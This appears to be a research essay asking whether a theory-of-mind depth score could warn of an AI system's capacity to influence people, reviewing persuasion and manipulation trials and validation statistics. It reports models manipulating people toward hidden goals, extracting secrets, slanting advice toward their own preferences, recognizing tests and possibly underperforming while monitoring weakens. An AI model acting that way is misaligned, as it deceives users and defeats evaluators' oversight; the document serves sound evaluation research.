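An AI system's overall influence therefore depends heavily on who runs it. Suppose a campaign messages a million strangers and 2% of them have a full conversation with its AI system. If the conversation moves their opinions by 13 points and the others don't change at all, the average change is 0.26 points, and most of that may fade within months. A popular chatbot that moved each of its users by one point would have almost four times that average effect, and could repeat it in later conversations.

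## Could a depth score warn of influence capability?

Before a company releases a new version of a popular chatbot, it would help to know how strongly the system can influence people. Trials with people can measure this, but they are slow and expensive. A test of modeling depth could give a quicker warning if its scores predicted the results of such trials well enough.

### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

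Google DeepMind tracks dangerous abilities in its models with thresholds called critical capability levels. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the company recently added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in direct conversation, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The company tests for this ability by measuring effects on people, not depth of reasoning.

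Its method comes from the study of 10,101 people that Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026. The participants lived in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, and the model was Gemini 3 Pro. Some people considered a public policy, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. Others divided a hypothetical sum between a safe and a risky investment fund, or chose between two invented dietary supplements.

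The researchers randomly assigned people to three conditions. In one, they gave Gemini a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or invent information. In the third, participants read cards that favored one side. The results therefore show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading, not the conversation's total effect.

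This table shows two measures of belief change, calculated from the study's participant counts. "Switched" is the share who changed sides among people who initially disagreed with the side Gemini or the cards favored. "Strengthened" is the share of everyone else who moved at least halfway from their first rating to the favored end of the scale.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | Gemini, hidden goal only | Gemini, instructions to manipulate |
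|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, switched | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, switched | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health, switched | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Gemini's advantage over the cards was largest in finance. In health, it strengthened fewer views than the cards did unless it had instructions to manipulate. King concludes that success in one domain does not predict success in another.

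Part of the difference between domains may come from the cards. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, strengthened 58% of views, while the finance cards strengthened only 17%, leaving Gemini much more room to improve on them. After talking to Gemini, people's views actually strengthened more often in health than in finance.

The study also tested only one model, so it can't show whether a model that outperforms others in finance would also outperform them in health. A single depth score would need that consistency, because it would give models the same ranking in every domain.

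In 22 of 24 comparisons, people in India also changed their beliefs and behavior at different rates from people in the other two countries. But those comparisons combine all three conditions, so they may reflect how readily people change their minds in general rather than how well Gemini persuaded them.

Effects on behavior were smaller than effects on belief. In finance, 62% of people risked a bonus on their chosen investment after talking to the version of Gemini instructed to manipulate, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In the other two domains, Gemini had no statistically significant effect on whether people gave up money.

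Akbulut and colleagues distinguish this "efficacy" from "propensity", or how often a model tries to manipulate people. In the policy conversations, another language model checked Gemini's responses for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it didn't. Yet nearly the same share of people switched sides in both conditions. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief, while casting doubt on other sources of information was associated with more.

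When language models played the participants, the share of Gemini's responses with manipulative cues rose to 64.5% and 22.3%. An evaluator who relied on these simulated users would have overestimated, by a factor of more than two, how often Gemini uses manipulative cues with real people.

### The case for a depth score

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen ranks the ways of testing for influence roughly by cost. Checking whether a model refuses to manipulate is cheapest, followed by conversations with simulated users, attacks by expert testers and monitoring of real use. Randomized trials with people are the most expensive, but she considers them the gold standard because influence depends on the person, the length of the interaction and the context as well as the model.

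A depth test would take fewer resources than most other methods. A developer could run the same questions on every version of a model during training and notice a sudden rise in the score before the public used the model. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) treats advanced theory of mind as a safety risk in itself and calls for better ways to evaluate it.

A depth test can also cover situations that researchers can't ethically create with people. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements partly because causing participants real harm would be wrong. In a simulated game, an AI system can deceive its partner for as long as the researchers like, without harming anyone.

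### Why the score could mislead

The most damaging failure would be giving a highly persuasive system a low score. In the large trials, persuasion rose with the number of factual claims. In the MindGames experiments, OpenAI's o3 won about half its games against people while asking them almost nothing. According to Gausen, her team used extra training to make small, open models as persuasive as the leading ones. If that training left a model's depth unchanged, a depth test would miss the increase in persuasiveness.

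High scores can mislead too, because depth helps only when it fits the partner. Several models overestimated people's sophistication in guessing games. A test with one correct answer per question measures whether a model can reason deeply, but not whether it can judge when to stop.

A depth score may also mostly reflect general ability. Models that reason well tend to do well on many tests, so depth could rise with persuasiveness without contributing to it. The score might still forecast influence in that case, but an ordinary reasoning test would forecast it just as well.

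Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, and a puzzle about who saw someone move a cake is easy to recognize as one. Models can also mistake real situations for tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that a model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. Developers might look for signs of deliberate underperformance in a model's written reasoning, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

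Some evidence suggests that models' preferences have little effect on their test scores. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that had consistent preferences between entities. On simple questions, two models were more accurate when the task favored an entity they preferred, but by less than one percentage point. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on complex tasks, though they did not directly measure deliberate underperformance.

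However, all five models slanted their donation advice toward their own preferences without being told to. Even an accurate depth score would not show which way a model steers people.

### Inferring hidden facts in conversation

AISI has also tested whether AI systems can infer hidden facts about a person by talking to them. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews this work as part of two years of AISI research with more than 80,000 participants. Gausen describes games in which 16,000 people had an incentive not to share information if their partner was an AI. She calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets in these games.

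This game is closer to real influence than a depth test is, because the system has to choose what to say to a real person, who may be suspicious. The researchers can check whether the system found the right answer. The game also tests part of planning theory of mind, since a persuader who can find out what someone knows and wants can choose a more suitable argument.

However, success in the game can have several causes. A system might ask good questions, notice small clues or combine harmless details into a correct guess. It might also succeed because people mistake it for a human and lower their guard. Anticipating that mistake takes a second nested step, but fluent small talk could lead people to make it even if the system doesn't anticipate it.

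The game also does not test the final step in planning theory of mind, such as working out which message would change the decision of a person known to be worried about money. A high score would be a good reason to test a system for personalized manipulation, but it would not show that the system can use what it learns to influence people.

### Predicting how far a belief will move

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured something closer to persuasion. In its study, PUPPET, 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In some conversations, the model had a hidden aim that served the system's owner, such as encouraging unnecessary spending. In others, its hidden aim was to benefit the user, or it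 had no hidden aim. In some versions, the model also used a profile of the person.

The researchers first checked whether existing tools for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that had changed people's beliefs most. Nearly all of them failed, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. A general rating of persuasiveness from 1 to 5 did better, but its correlation was only 0.14. Like the cue counts in the Gemini study, these tools describe a model's language but don't measure its effect on people.

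Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcript and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second. The models' predictions were considerably better than the detectors' results.

| Model | Correlation with actual shift | Average predicted shift | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 6.1 | 21.9 |
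| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 5.5 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 3.2 | 21.3 |

The average actual shift was 3.3 points. Gemini and Llama overestimated how much people change, although the paper's abstract states that the models systematically underestimate it. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores clearly helped only DeepSeek.

A correlation of 0.46 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Individual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so predicting the average shift for everyone would give a typical error of about 22 points. GPT-4o reduced that error by roughly a tenth, and Llama hardly reduced it. Some of the models' predictive success may come from the first rating alone, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to rise. A fair test would compare the models with a simple formula that uses only that rating.

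Despite these weak results, predicting belief change may be a better basis for a warning than counting nested steps. It takes only a shallow partner model, but the model has to be accurate about real people. It is also cheap to repeat, because researchers can test each new model on the same 1,035 conversations without recruiting anyone. (They would have to keep some of the data private so that developers couldn't train on it.)

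A model that predicts persuasion well can also be used to persuade, as in the reply-selection method of Hackenburg and colleagues. But their predictor compared possible replies before the system sent one, while the PUPPET task uses finished conversations. An evaluator would get more relevant evidence by asking a model which of several replies would be most persuasive, then testing those replies on people.

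### Whether higher theory-of-mind scores improve conversations

If theory-of-mind tests measure an ability that matters in conversation, raising a model's score should make it better at dealing with people. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* They used two prompting methods, reflecting on future events and taking another person's perspective, and two kinds of training. These methods improved both models' scores on existing theory-of-mind tests.

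The improvement did not carry over to practical tasks with simulated users. On questions about math, physics and moral reasoning, overall accuracy changed by between −1.8 and +0.3 percentage points, depending on the model and method. No method produced a statistically significant gain on these questions, or in document editing or coding. One trained version of Llama did significantly worse in physics, losing 6.6 points.

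The methods helped more in supportive conversations about problems such as anxiety. GPT-4o improved significantly on every aspect the researchers rated, but the gains were small. In one collection of counseling conversations, the largest overall gain for either model was 0.21 points, on scores of about 7.5. The trained versions of Llama got significantly worse on safety and ethics.

Gong and colleagues also asked 100 people to talk about a problem that mattered to them, such as a job crisis, and to rank replies from different versions of a model. The researchers concluded that the improvements were often too subtle for people to notice.

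These results suggest that a higher score does not necessarily mean a greater ability to deal with people. The methods may have taught the models to answer test questions without changing much else. However, the study measured helpfulness, not influence. An AI counselor that understands someone slightly better may seem no different to her, but an AI negotiator with the same advantage might get a better price without her noticing.

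### A worked validation

An evaluator can check a depth score directly by giving several models the test, measuring how much each one influences people, and calculating the correlation between score and influence. With 12 models, the correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level.

Random error in both measurements makes this harder to achieve. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences, with 1 meaning no random error. Suppose the true correlation between depth and influence is 0.7, the depth test has a reliability of 0.7 and the influence trial has a reliability of 0.6. The expected correlation is then

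0.7 × √(0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.45

which is well below 0.58. A strong real relationship would produce a significant result only about three times in ten. If the evaluator did observe 0.45, the true value of that error-weakened correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.17 to 0.81. A result that isn't significant would therefore be poor evidence that the score is useless, and one that is would probably exaggerate the correlation that a larger study would find.

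Recruiting more people raises the expected correlation only modestly. Suppose the models' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and individual belief shifts vary as much as in PUPPET. Excluding control groups, a reliability of 0.6 requires about 180 people per model, or 2,200 in all. A reliability of 0.9 requires about 1,090 per model, or 13,000 in all, but raises the expected correlation only to 0.56.

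Adding models is more effective. With the original reliabilities, the evaluator needs about 36 reasonably independent models for an 80% chance of a significant result. Twelve versions from three developers provide less information than 12 unrelated models, because versions from the same developer share much of their training.

Even a significant correlation might only reflect general ability. Write D for depth, I for influence and G for general ability. The correlation between depth and influence among models of equal general ability is

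r(D, I given G) = [r(D,I) − r(D,G)·r(I,G)] / √[(1 − r(D,G)²)·(1 − r(I,G)²)]

If depth and influence correlate at 0.5, depth and general ability at 0.8, and influence and general ability at 0.6, then the partial correlation between depth and influence, controlling for general ability, is (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04. An evaluator who already knew each model's general ability would learn almost nothing more about its influence from its depth score.

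### Varying depth within one model

A stronger design would vary the depth of partner modeling within a single AI model and measure the effect on people. General ability, knowledge and writing style would stay roughly the same, so any difference in influence would be easier to attribute to depth.

Gausen describes a precedent from her team's research on AI companionship. Hannah Kirk and colleagues used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity, to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They then followed 3,500 people for a month. People became most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking versions. A correlation can miss this pattern because the rise at low levels and the fall at high levels partly cancel out. Influence might also peak at moderate depth if modeling a person too deeply makes an agent misjudge her.

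Researchers could run such an experiment without finding a steering vector for depth. Before each reply, a program could prompt the model to make a prediction at a set depth. A shallow version would predict how the person will react. A deeper version would also predict what she thinks the AI system wants, and a still deeper one would add what she thinks the system expects of her. All versions would have the same facts, write equally long plans, and send replies of the same length after the same delay. Otherwise the deeper versions might persuade people better just by making more claims.

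The researchers would first have to check that the settings work. Each version should reach its intended level on a depth test but score the same as the others on an unrelated reasoning test. The researchers should also record how accurately each version predicts the person's reactions, to separate the effect of depth from the effect of calibration.

People would then negotiate or discuss a choice with a randomly assigned version, and half would be warned that the agent may have a hidden goal. If depth matters mainly with suspicious partners, the deeper versions' advantage should be largest among people who were warned. The small pilot by He and colleagues pointed in that direction, but both sides were language models.

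The experiment would be large but feasible. If individual shifts again have a standard deviation of 22 points, it would need about 1,900 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two versions. Four versions would need about 7,600 people, fewer than took part in the Gemini study. Testing whether the effect differs for people who received the warning would take considerably more.

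One such experiment would show whether depth contributes to influence in that model and task. Researchers would still need to compare many models to show that a depth score can rank them by influence, because depth can contribute to influence without determining which models have the most. The comparison alone would not show that depth causes influence, since a score can predict influence for other reasons.

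### What a high or low score would justify

An evaluator could conclude from a high score that a system can follow long chains of expectations when a task calls for it. That would be a good reason to test it on people sooner, especially in negotiations, in bluffing games and with people who have reason to distrust it. But the score doesn't show whether the system judges real people correctly or has any tendency to deceive them, so it wouldn't justify calling the system manipulative or even persuasive.

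A low score justifies less, because it shows only that the model did not demonstrate depth under the test's conditions. A product built around the same model might do much better, as the tests with nested-belief stories showed. The system might also influence people in ways that need little depth.

Even if validation went well, a low score would not reliably show that a model has little capacity to influence people. Suppose again that depth and influence truly correlate at 0.7 and that the depth test has a reliability of 0.7. If test scores and influence are jointly normally distributed, about 30% of the models that score below the median on the test would be above the median in influence. A developer who skipped human trials for low-scoring models would miss many of the more influential ones.

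Changes between versions of the same model may be more informative than comparisons between different models. If the depth score rises sharply while general reasoning scores stay the same, an evaluator has a specific reason to repeat the human trials. She would still need to repeat them after any training that rewards persuasion, even if the depth score didn't change.
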